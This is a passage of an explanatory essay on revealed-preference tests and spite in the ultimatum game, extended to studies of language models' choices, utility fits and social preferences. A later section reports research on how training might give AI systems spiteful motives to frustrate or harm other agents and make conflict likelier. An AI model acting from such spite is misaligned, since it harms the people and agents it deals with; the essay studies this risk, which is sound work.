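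Refusing low offers earns a resentful chooser more money only if proposers know he does it. Suppose the proposers who know offer him 4 dollars and the rest offer 2. He accepts the 4 dollars and refuses the 2, while someone who accepts every offer would get 2 dollars from each proposer. On average he earns more only if over half of the proposers know he refuses low offers. In an anonymous game played once, none of them know, so he loses 2 dollars whenever someone offers 2.

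A responder who cares only about money might therefore want to bind himself in advance to refusing low offers. Ahmed treats a similar wish in the party guest as a sign of irrationality. But the guest could have had one glass simply by stopping, while the responder can't get 4 dollars unless the proposer offers it. Binding himself changes what she offers, so his wish to be bound doesn't show that his choices are inconsistent.

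Suppose the responder hasn't bound himself, and the proposer offers 2 dollars despite the threat of refusal. If nobody else will find out what the responder does, refusing costs him 2 dollars and can't bring him a better offer. He might reply that refusing is part of a plan that was worth adopting. Gustafsson calls this resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even when one would otherwise choose differently. Gustafsson rejects it, and separability explains why the plan can't help here. The 4 dollars that made it attractive are no longer available, and a man who wants only money prefers 2 dollars to nothing.

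A defender of resolute choice could answer that the plan and the refusal can't be separated so easily. If proposers are good at judging character, they will recognize a man who would give in at the last moment, and they will offer him 1 dollar. Only someone who really would refuse can get the 4 dollars. This is a good reason to want to be that kind of person, but a weaker reason to refuse the 2 dollars now. The benefit comes from proposers believing, before they make their offers, that the person would refuse a low one, and this proposer either didn't know that or didn't believe it.

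The answer changes if other people will hear about the refusal. If refusing 2 dollars today persuades tomorrow's proposer to offer 4 dollars instead of 1, the responder loses 2 dollars and gains 3. A purely selfish person could refuse for this reason, without any resentment. But this motive can't explain all refusals, since responders in the experiments by Abbink and colleagues still rejected many unequal offers when proposers couldn't learn from the rejections.

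Resentment can make the threat to refuse a low offer credible without a plan or a promise. When the offer arrives, the resentful man prefers to refuse it, so he doesn't have to force himself to carry out an earlier decision. This may make resentment a useful trait, but its usefulness isn't his reason for refusing. He would refuse even if he knew that the trait had cost him money over his lifetime.

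Ahmed's idea that we should be able to talk an irrational person out of their choices helps to distinguish the resentful man from the man who wants only money. We might persuade the resentful man to accept by telling him that the proposer had no better offer to make. That would correct a false belief, which Ahmed distinguishes from irrationality. If his beliefs are correct, we can only remind him that the offer has already been made and that refusing will cost him 2 dollars. That is a good reason to accept for the man who wants only money, and whose refusal nobody will hear about, but the resentful man already knew it and still prefers to refuse.

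## Do revealed-preference tests show that AI systems have utility functions?

Revealed-preference tests need only a record of choices, so researchers can apply them without knowing what the chooser's feelings and reasons are, or whether it has any. Since 2023, economists and computer scientists have applied these tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a prompt describes two options and asks for A or B, researchers count the token the model produces as its choice.

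A language model is in some ways a better subject than a student, because an experimenter can ask it the same question hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation, so it can't get bored or try to match its earlier answers. But it is less clear whose choices the experimenter is recording, because a prompt can tell the model to answer as an economist, a cautious investor or a named person. As with people, a utility function that fits the choices doesn't show that the model wants anything.

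### Dividing budgets

In 2023 Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to divide budgets in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that the model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people score in comparable experiments. A CCEI of 0.997 means that shrinking every budget by 0.3% would remove the contradictions in the choices.

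Andrews emphasises that Afriat's theorem holds in both directions. If a model's choices satisfy GARP, some utility function fits them, and no further test of the same choices can show that they conflict with utility maximisation.

The function may be trivial, however. A program that always splits its budget equally between any two goods never violates GARP, because its choices maximise the product of the two quantities. A program that spends everything on the first good also satisfies GARP. We therefore can't tell from a high CCEI whether GPT-3.5 was weighing the goods against each other or following a rule of thumb.

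Andrews thinks the tests were demanding enough for Chen and colleagues' purposes, but notes that they used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. More goods and budgets would create more opportunities to detect inconsistent choices, and the extra questions would be inexpensive. Drawing the prices at random would also help, because the CCEI can equal 1 despite a GARP violation when an option the chooser passed over cost exactly what they spent. Andrews proves that if prices come from a continuous range and the model always spends its whole budget, such ties have zero probability, so a CCEI of 1 means that the choices satisfy GARP.

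Andrews also describes later studies that went beyond these four areas. In 2024 Seror extended the budget test to moral choices and found that models differed in what they chose. In 2025 Wen found that giving a model a specialised role, such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist", made its choices substantially less consistent with GARP.

A model's choices in different roles can contradict each other even if its choices within each role are consistent. An analyst who combines the choices a model makes as an economist with those it makes as a biotechnologist is treating two choosers as one, much like someone who combines a man's choices from before and after an insult. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each batch of questions, so that a change of role can't explain any contradictions within a batch.

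GARP also leaves out beliefs. A utility maximiser needs probabilities as well as a utility function to divide money between assets that pay off in different circumstances. Echenique and Saito found the exact condition under which one set of probabilities and one concave utility function fit a series of such choices. Andrews knows of no study that has applied this condition to a language model.

### Choosing between described outcomes

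Most of the things a model might have preferences about don't have prices, so *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses forced choices. Each prompt describes two outcomes, and the model has to pick one. The 510 outcomes fall into 30 categories, including films, sports, jobs, legal rights for AI systems, power-seeking and self-preservation.

The answers can vary between attempts, so the analyst fits a random utility model with an average value for each outcome. If the language model picks one outcome over another nine times out of ten, the first should have a much higher value. If it does so only six times out of ten, the two values should be close.

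Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fit language models' choices well, and that the models' preferences were stable, mostly transitive, and more coherent in more capable models. They conclude that language models develop value systems that their developers didn't program, and they propose a research agenda for measuring and controlling these value systems.

A good fit here is real evidence because a function with one value for each outcome can't fit every possible pattern of choices. The 510 outcomes form about 130,000 pairs, and the function would fit badly if the model chose between them at random or if its preferences often formed cycles.

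The analyst estimates a separate value for each outcome from choices involving that outcome. The resulting utility function therefore predicts nothing about an outcome that wasn't in the experiment, even one that differs only slightly from an outcome that was.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether the preferences extend to such cases. The researchers took some of the original outcomes and created six variants of each, three with less of whatever made the outcome worth choosing and three with more. The variants might range from a village getting a well that is dry for most of the year to clean water piped to every house. If a model prefers the original outcome to some alternative, and prefers an improved version to the original, it shouldn't prefer the alternative to the improved version.

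After checks by human reviewers and by GPT-5.5, 100 ladders remained. Ajayi and colleagues compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed half the time. This produced 3,000 seven-step curves for each model. A curve passes if the model never picks a better version of an outcome less often than a worse one. These are the pass rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning before the answer:

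| Version of GPT-5.4 | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved all three, and Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that also found reasoning made models satisfy the axioms of expected utility more often. Size mattered less than reasoning, and the largest version did worse than the middle one in both columns, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that coherence grows with capability.

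The test is strict, because one answer out of 20 can make a curve fail. If the six steps of a curve were independent, a pass rate of 58.6% would mean each step went the right way about 91% of the time. Seven different rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 attempts. So GPT-5.4's choices have a lot of structure, even though no fixed set of values fits them all.

In another respect, the test is lenient. A program that always answered "A" would pick the ladder's statement in exactly half of the trials at every step. Because that rate never falls, the program would pass on every curve. Ajayi and colleagues use other measures to check that moving up a ladder affects the answers.

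### What a single token can prove

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looked at the numbers from which a language model produces its answer. Before each token, the model calculates a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability that it produces token i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the token's score, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If τ is 1 and the scores are 3 for A and 1 for B, the odds of A over B are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1.

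Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is exactly a random utility model. Suppose we add an independent random error, multiplied by τ, to each score and pick the token with the highest total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the formula above gives each token's probability of being picked. Economists use the same logit model for human choices, but they have to estimate a person's utilities, whereas anyone with access to a language model's internal numbers can read its scores.

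The proof assumes nothing about what the AI model values, so it can't be evidence that the AI model values anything. A logit model fits the choices on any one menu by construction. For example, if a program answered "A" 70% of the time without reading the options, we could represent its answers perfectly by giving A a score 0.85 higher than B's.

The scores depend on the whole prompt, though, and can change whenever the menu does. If the analyst accepts new scores for each menu, the fit is trivial, as it is when a utility function includes the menu in every option's description. To test for a utility function, the analyst has to check whether an option keeps the same value relative to the others when its position changes or a different option appears beside it.

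### Portfolios that should be equally good

To test this, Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models choices between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with one token, without reasoning first. Seven were open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. For the other five, Buchanan and Foster relied mainly on repeated answers.

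All twelve passed the easiest test by always giving a higher probability to a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. The table shows their scores on three others, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Identical portfolios | Transitivity | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
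| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

In the first test, A and B are the same portfolio, so a model should be equally likely to choose either label. Most of the models scored near 0, which means they almost always chose the same label. All but one of the open-weight models favoured the first option.

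Buchanan and Foster think this bias has no economic consequence when the portfolios are identical, because the investor gets the same thing either way. But it can decide the choice when the portfolios are close in value. Suppose the second portfolio scores 1 unit higher, but the model adds 2 units to whichever comes first. The model will usually pick the first portfolio, and if we swap them, it will usually pick the other one.

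For the transitivity test, Buchanan and Foster removed the bonus for the first position by presenting each menu in both orders and combining the results. In the example, the score for the first position minus the score for the second is 1 in the original order and 3 after the swap. Half the difference between these numbers is 1, the true advantage of the better portfolio. The high transitivity scores therefore apply to the preferences left after this correction, while someone who asks for advice once gets an answer that includes the bonus.

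The last test adds a third portfolio that is worse than the other two on both return and risk. In a logit model with stable utilities, this addition doesn't change the odds of choosing one of the original portfolios over the other, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. A score of 0.92 means the odds changed by about 17%, a score of 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of roughly fifteen.

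These failures don't necessarily violate condition alpha. If adding a bad option changes the odds in favour of the top choice from 60:1 to 4:1, it is still the favourite, and an ordinary ranking still represents the choices. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences isn't, and that this instability affects choices only when two options are nearly equal.

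They also fitted a specific utility function,

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. It was positive for all twelve models, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. The first of these models would rather have a return of 14% with a standard deviation of 40% than a return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and the second would take the safer portfolio. With just β and a scale factor, the formula accounts for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' position-corrected scores across 680 menus.

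This is probably the best evidence that a language model's choices can fit a simple utility function, but it covers only one kind of decision and only answers that the models gave without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster don't claim that the same preferences would hold after longer deliberation or in other kinds of economic choice.

### Do models choose what they say they prefer?

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared how often models endorsed a principle when asked about it in general terms with how often they followed it in concrete scenarios. To measure endorsement, they wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and rephrased each in ten ways.

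On average, the rate at which GPT-4.1 endorsed a principle differed from the rate at which it followed that principle by 37 percentage points. The average gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 36 points. On questions about reciprocity, the gap was 62 points for GPT-4.1 but 29 for Gemini.

Not all of these gaps are inconsistencies. In one scenario, a self-driving car has to hit either five pedestrians or one, and in another it has to hit either five or two. Someone could reasonably swerve in the first case and not in the second, and a utility function could represent both choices. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model is told that it is Peter and has to choose which of two women he likes. If its two answers differ, it may simply be treating Peter as unusual.

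The model is also asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, and then has to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse, with no neutral option. The experiment shows that a model's general statements are a poor guide to its choices, but a utility function might still fit those choices.

Both halves of that experiment used questions about imaginary situations. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) made a model's choices affect what it did next. They first asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about. Each model then controlled an agent in a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, two had coding problems and repetitive tasks, and the fourth had letters that criticised and belittled the model.

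In some sessions, the model could move freely. In others, after it had read four letters, entering a room began to cost coins: 20 for the favourite topics and 2 for the criticism, from a starting balance of 200. In a third condition, the model started with nothing and entering a room earned coins, 2 for the favourite topics and 20 for the criticism. There were ten sessions for each model in each condition. The table shows the average number of letters read per session, with the favourite topics first and the criticism second:

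| Model | Free movement | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

When they could move freely, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly chose the topics they had named as favourites, while Sonnet 3.7 hardly favoured its own. Only Opus 4 still read more letters on its favourite topics when reading criticism earned ten times as many coins. Sonnet 4's change of behaviour isn't irrational in itself, since a utility function can value both coins and topics.

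The difference between the effects of charges and rewards is harder to explain. In both conditions, choosing the favourite topics over the criticism leaves the model 18 coins worse off. If each coin is always worth the same, the model should make the same choice in both. Yet Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 read slightly more letters on their favourite topics when entry cost coins, and far more of the critical letters when entry earned them. Coins might be worth less to a model that already has 200, or the models might respond differently to losses and gains, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

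The prices were also a weaker test of preference than they seem. A model that paid 20 coins once could stay and read every letter in the room, although Sonnet 4 failed to understand this. Nobody told the models what the coins were for. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty, and some models went in and out of the critical room just to collect coins, without reading anything. Tagliabue and Dung see notable agreement between the models' stated preferences and their behavior, but remain uncertain whether their methods measure the models' welfare, as the study intended.

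### Putting a price on someone else's preferences

Companies may also use language models to estimate what a customer wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a written description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways. In one, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In the other, they named two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

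Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $300 for a flight priced at $220 and up to $450 for one priced at $360. The first flight is then worth $80 more than its price and the second $90 more, so the person should prefer the second until its price rises by $10. If the model's direct answer is that the second flight would have to be $40 cheaper for the person to be indifferent, that answer implies the person should choose the first flight, which contradicts the model's estimates.

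The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. Ford and colleagues divided the questions into nine groups and tested whether one utility function could reproduce each model's average answers in each group. Five models failed this test in all nine groups, and Qwen failed it in four. Even with the best-fitting function, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

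In 48 comparisons, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers once for GPT-5.5 and six times for Claude Opus 4.8. However, the test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person however much they have already spent. Ford and colleagues note that people also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and without a human comparison we can't tell whether the models are less consistent than people.

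These answers concern a user's preferences, not the model's own. A model could make consistent choices for itself and still be bad at estimating what someone else would pay.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are also among the newest models in any of the studies discussed here. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models, including some much older ones such as GPT-4o, and Tagliabue and Dung used models from 2025. Neither study included the two newer models, so the results don't show how they would choose for themselves.

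### Training a model to be consistent

Andrews suggests using consistency tests for training as well as evaluation. A developer would generate budget problems, record the model's choices, calculate 1 − CCEI and adjust the model to reduce it. This would require no labeled answers, because the penalty depends only on whether the choices are consistent with one another.

For the same reason, the penalty doesn't favour one utility function over another. The program that spends half its budget on each good has a penalty of zero, and so does a model that consistently maximises something terrible. Andrews accepts this and proposes the penalties as an addition to other training methods.

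Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) so that the difference between its scores for A and B matched the difference in utility for an investor with a chosen β. With a target β of 0.0001, which makes an investor nearly indifferent to risk, the trained model's estimated β was 0.000087. With a target of 0.0045, it was 0.00456. Both estimates are close enough for practical purposes. Buchanan and Foster also report that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but each estimate is more than three of their reported standard errors from its target.

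Training also nearly eliminated the bias between identical portfolios, raising the model's score from 0.836 to about 0.99 in both versions. The score for ignoring irrelevant options rose from 0.920 to 0.948 in the nearly risk-neutral version but fell to 0.800 in the cautious one. A model can therefore learn the intended attitude to risk while becoming more sensitive to an option that shouldn't matter.

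The significance of passing a revealed-preference test depends on how the model was trained. Mazeika and colleagues found coherent preferences in models that nobody had trained to satisfy the axioms, which was evidence that ordinary training had organised the models' choices in an unplanned way. If developers start penalising violations of the axioms, the same result will mainly show that the penalty worked. The utility function will represent the choices equally well in either case, because the representation depends only on the choices, not on what caused them.

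After such training, the informative tests are those the training didn't cover. Andrews suggests having a second model search for problems that expose contradictions, and counting conflicting answers to reworded versions of the same problem as violations. Buchanan and Foster tested their trained models on menus that hadn't appeared in training, which rules out simple memorisation. But those menus still offered portfolios in the same kind of prompt, so we don't know whether the cautious version would also be cautious about buying insurance or choosing a medical treatment.

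## Does an AI system that rejects an unfair offer act from spite?

A single rejection can't show that an AI system acts from spite. A language model that turns down 2 dollars out of 10 might be choosing as a spiteful, resentful or inequity-averse person would. It might also be repeating what people did in published experiments, which most human responders have never read about. Most language models that researchers have tested accept low offers more readily than people do, so the question comes up less often than one might expect.

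### Most models take the money

In a typical prompt, from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the model is a responder and another player proposes how to divide $100. The model must give the smallest amount it would accept, as a whole number with no explanation. The prompt includes no information about the proposer, so the model's answer can't be a reaction to anything the proposer has done.

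Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, asked four models for the smallest offer they would accept and collected 100 valid answers from each. GPT-4o answered $1 every time. Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B) also gave significantly lower minimums than people do, but DeepSeek-V3 did not.

As a dictator, GPT-4o always gave away half the money. That rules out linear spite, because someone with any positive s would have kept everything. The Fehr-Schmidt function fits both choices if α, the weight on being behind, is no more than about 0.01 and β, the weight on being ahead, is at least 0.5. GPT-4o therefore chose like someone who strongly dislikes being ahead and hardly minds being behind, which is the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed about people.

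*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same reversal for Google's Gemma, with an estimated α of 0.454 and β of 0.542. This α is hard to reconcile with Gemma's behaviour, because Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, while in the standard formula a person with an α of 0.454 refuses anything below about 24% of the sum. Economists often call α "envy" and β "guilt", as *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) does, but a high β only summarises Gemma's choices and doesn't show that it feels guilty.

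All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

### Stricter when someone else is the victim

Models that would take a dollar for themselves may still punish unfairness towards others. In third-party punishment games, an observer can pay to reduce the earnings of someone who has split money unfairly with another player. *Outraged AI* (2025) found that language models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times the human odds for OpenAI's o3-mini and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1.

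The models' punishment rates jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed about the same as the splits became more unequal. People punished more as unfairness grew and less as punishing became more expensive, and the models were less sensitive to the cost. The models' behavior looks more like a rule against unequal splits than a trade-off between payoffs, because a linear dislike of inequality should make a 20–10 split much more worth punishing than a 16–14 split.

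But models differ a good deal. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), GPT models punished very unfair splits more often than people did, and DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair splits at a high rate almost regardless of cost. Qwen 2.5 rarely punished anyone.

A single value of s would be hard to fit to a model that accepts $1 out of $100 and also pays to punish unfair dividers. Accepting the dollar requires an s of at most 1/99, and a model with so little spite would pay no more than about a cent to take away a dollar. But these experiments used different models and prompts, so they don't show that any one model does both.

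### Sadness, personas and system prompts

Sad or disgusted people reject unfair offers more often than people in a neutral mood. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether the same is true of language models. The models played the responder and had to accept or reject every whole-dollar offer below half of the pot, for pots of $5 to $15.

They induced emotions either by putting an emotional persona or a short story in the prompt, or by adding a pattern of numbers associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity as it produced text. With both methods, inducing sadness or disgust made Qwen3 (4B) reject more unfair offers. Most of the other models shifted in the same direction, but a version of Olmo 3 (7B) without step-by-step reasoning showed weaker or contrary effects.

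Resentment, as defined here, can't explain the increase, because the proposer has done nothing different. Fixed spite and inequity aversion can't explain it either, because the payoffs are the same. An analyst could count "2 dollars while sad" as a separate outcome, but would then need to say in advance how sadness changes its value.

Tak and colleagues suggest the simpler possibility that a model told to be sad is reproducing published findings about sad people. Researchers have studied the ultimatum game so often that the models' training data probably describe how sadness and disgust affect responders. Changing a model's internal activity directly doesn't rule this out, since the model also learned its internal representation of sadness from human writing.

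In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Llama 3.3 (70B) while it played the ultimatum game. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into features that people can label. The strongest features concerned economic trade-offs, cooperation versus competition, and negotiating language. A weaker one had the label "Descriptions of experimental procedures and participant tasks in research studies". This suggests that the model may have recognised the game as an experiment, but it doesn't show that this recognition caused its answer.

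In the same study, Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect altruism from the model's internal activity, using accepted offers as examples of high altruism and rejected offers as examples of low altruism. These labels assume that accepting an offer is altruistic, but a selfish responder also accepts every positive offer. The classifier may therefore have learned to detect acceptance, whatever the reason for it.

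Prompts can greatly change the smallest offer a responder will accept. When Fan and colleagues gave Llama six worked examples and varied how many showed an offer being accepted, its minimum ranged from roughly 10 to 40 tokens out of 100. Wang and colleagues assigned personas, such as an age, an ethnicity or an occupation, and found that responders' answers changed significantly in just over half of 56 comparisons. Models were more sensitive to personas as responders than in any other role the study tested.

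The company that runs a chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues tested eight system prompts on eight models in the dictator game in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025). Very short prompts made little difference. A long one written for DeepSeek made several models more generous, including models from Google and OpenAI, while one written for Claude had little effect. Gemini was also far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin". There is no comparable test for responders, but if similar changes affect how much a model demands, an estimate of its spite would apply only to the model with the prompt used in the test.

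### Why spite in AI systems might be dangerous

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses a broader definition of spite. It calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, the agent is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This covers vengefulness and hostility to a particular group as well as a general wish to harm others. By this definition, a resentful responder who wants the proposer to suffer for her offer is spiteful, but one who punishes her only to get better offers in future is not.

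Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might produce such a motive:

- Other agents may give in to a system that they expect to accept heavy losses in a fight, so a spiteful system may do better in training.
- Hurting others may directly improve a system's score, particularly if developers keep whichever system does best relative to its rivals.
- A system that learns from human behaviour may pick up retaliation from people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them.
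- A system may learn to punish in situations where punishment is useful and then do so where it isn't.

Suppose two systems have 5 points each, and one can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. It would end up with 4 points and its rival with 2. That choice is a mistake if developers reward systems for their own points, but it turns a tie into a win if they keep only the system with the higher score.

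The fourth could happen if systems in training cooperate because each would punish any defection forever. If nobody defects, the punishment never occurs, so training can't make it less severe.

Spite could make conflict more likely by making a fight seem less bad. Suppose two systems are bargaining over 10 units, and each expects to end up with 3 if they fight. Two selfish systems would both accept any split that gives each at least 3. If each instead subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own (s = 0.5), fighting is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and each needs at least 4.33 units to prefer a settlement. The range of shares acceptable to both shrinks from 3–7 to 4.33–5.67. At s = 1, only an equal split is left. When neither side knows exactly what the other will accept, a narrower range makes it easier for their demands to be incompatible.

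Macé and colleagues also worry that spite could stop well-behaved AI systems from forming alliances against dangerous ones, and that a system might cause suffering because it values harm for its own sake. They focus on preferences because agents usually try to preserve what they value, so a spiteful preference might last longer than a habit.

Macé and colleagues suggest making AI systems less spiteful by rewarding them for absolute rather than relative performance, removing unnecessary zero-sum games from training and filtering out examples of spiteful behaviour. One objection is that rivals may offer worse deals to a system they believe is less spiteful, just as proposers can offer less to a responder who accepts everything. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may know little about what determines the system's preferences.

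These arguments are not evidence that AI systems are spiteful. Macé and colleagues don't report a system that acquired spite in any of these ways, and they aren't confident that developers could reduce spite in a system whose goals had already gone wrong. The experiments with sadness and disgust are some indirect evidence that models can pick up human patterns of rejection, but a model can copy those patterns without acquiring a wish to hurt anyone.

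### What could explain one rejection?

Macé and colleagues say that researchers need better tests for spite, because a well-designed system should sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour. A model might reject 2 dollars out of 10 for at least six reasons. It could be acting from spite, inequity aversion or resentment. It could also be following a learned norm that people should refuse unfair offers, or a bargaining policy of refusing bad offers to get better ones. Or it might have recognised the ultimatum game and given the answer it predicted the experimenter expected.

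Users could even want an AI system to follow a norm or bargaining policy of rejecting unfair offers. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, surveyed 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents judged a rejection by a language model acting for someone else to be no less appropriate than the same rejection by a person. A developer might therefore train a model to refuse low offers without giving it any dislike of the proposer.

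More observations of behaviour can't fully solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function, R, represents what the agent wants, and a planner, p, represents how it turns what it wants into actions. Together they explain a policy π, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation, if

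p(R) = π

Suppose a model's policy is to reject offers below 3 dollars and accept the rest. It might get a reward for each action that follows this policy and always choose the action with the highest reward. It might have the opposite reward function and always choose the action with the lowest reward. Or it might want nothing and just follow the policy. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so no behavioural experiment can tell them apart. Under the second explanation, the model resembles Rubinstein and Salant's chooser, who consistently picks whatever makes him least happy.

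Preferring simpler explanations does not reliably rule out these strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that they are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. Given a program that describes the policy, constructing each of them takes only a few extra instructions. A more sensible account, in which the model has recognisable goals and makes predictable mistakes, may well be more complicated.

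To infer goals from behaviour, we therefore have to assume something about how goals lead to behaviour. Revealed preference theory usually assumes that the chooser takes the option with the highest utility. This may be wrong for a language model, but it at least lets us design situations in which some of the six explanations predict different choices.

### Five cases that separate some of the motives

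The table shows what three kinds of responder would do in five situations. The spiteful one has an s of 0.5, and the inequity-averse one has weights of 0.5 on being behind and 0.25 on being ahead. The resentful one wants money but will give it up to punish a person who chose to treat it badly. The numbers in brackets are the utility of accepting or paying, then the utility of the alternative.

| Situation | Spite | Inequity aversion | Resentment |
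|---|---|---|---|
| A proposer offers 2 out of 10 | reject (−2, 0) | reject (−1, 0) | reject |
| The proposer had no alternative | reject (−2, 0) | reject (−1, 0) | accept |
| Chance set the split | reject (−2, 0) | reject (−1, 0) | accept |
| Impunity game, where the proposer keeps 8 either way | accept (−2, −4) | accept (−1, −4) | depends on the kind of resentment |
| Both have 5, and the chooser can pay 1 to cost the other 3 | pay (3, 2.5) | don't pay (3.5, 5) | don't pay |

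In the first three cases, accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −2 to the spiteful responder and 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 to the inequity-averse one. In the impunity game, refusing leaves the other player's 8 untouched, so both do better by taking the 2. A responder whose resentment consists only of wanting to punish the proposer also takes the 2, but one who doesn't want to accept money from her refuses.

Only the last case separates spite from inequity aversion. In it, the chooser can give up a point to turn a 5–5 split into 4 for itself and 2 for the other player. The spiteful chooser does so because it values the new split at 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3 and the even split at 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The inequity-averse chooser keeps the even split, which it values at 5, because giving up a point would also put it 2 ahead, an outcome it values at only 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 3.5.

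A model that declines to give up points to reduce the other player's could still be mildly spiteful. The spiteful chooser makes that trade only if s is above 1/3, but rejects 2 out of 10 if s is above 1/4. A model with an s of 0.3 would reject the offer and leave the other player's points alone. The test would detect milder spite if the model had to give up fewer points to do the same damage. The definition that Macé and colleagues use also includes vengefulness, so a model could decline the trade in this case and still be spiteful in their sense.

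The other three explanations are harder to separate. A system following a simple norm of refusing any share below 30% would reject the offer in each of the first four cases and pay nothing in the fifth. A more refined norm might make exceptions for offers set by chance and for proposers who had no choice, and following it would then look like resentment.

Having the model propose offers as well as respond to them could help show whether it is following a moral norm. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe prove that people who give enough weight to what would happen if everyone followed their strategy don't propose offers they would reject. If a model rejects 2 dollars and then offers 2 dollars when the roles are reversed, it probably isn't applying that kind of norm.

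A policy of rejecting unfair offers to get better ones can produce the same choices as resentment in all five cases, provided that the resentment is only a wish to punish. The policy gives no reason to reject when a wheel picks the offer or when the proposer has nothing better to give, because rejecting can't improve the offer. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could tell the model that nobody will ever learn about its rejection, much as Abbink and colleagues hid responders' reactions from proposers. A purely strategic responder would then accept. But a model might have learned the policy in repeated games and still apply it where it no longer helps, so a rejection wouldn't rule out the bargaining explanation.

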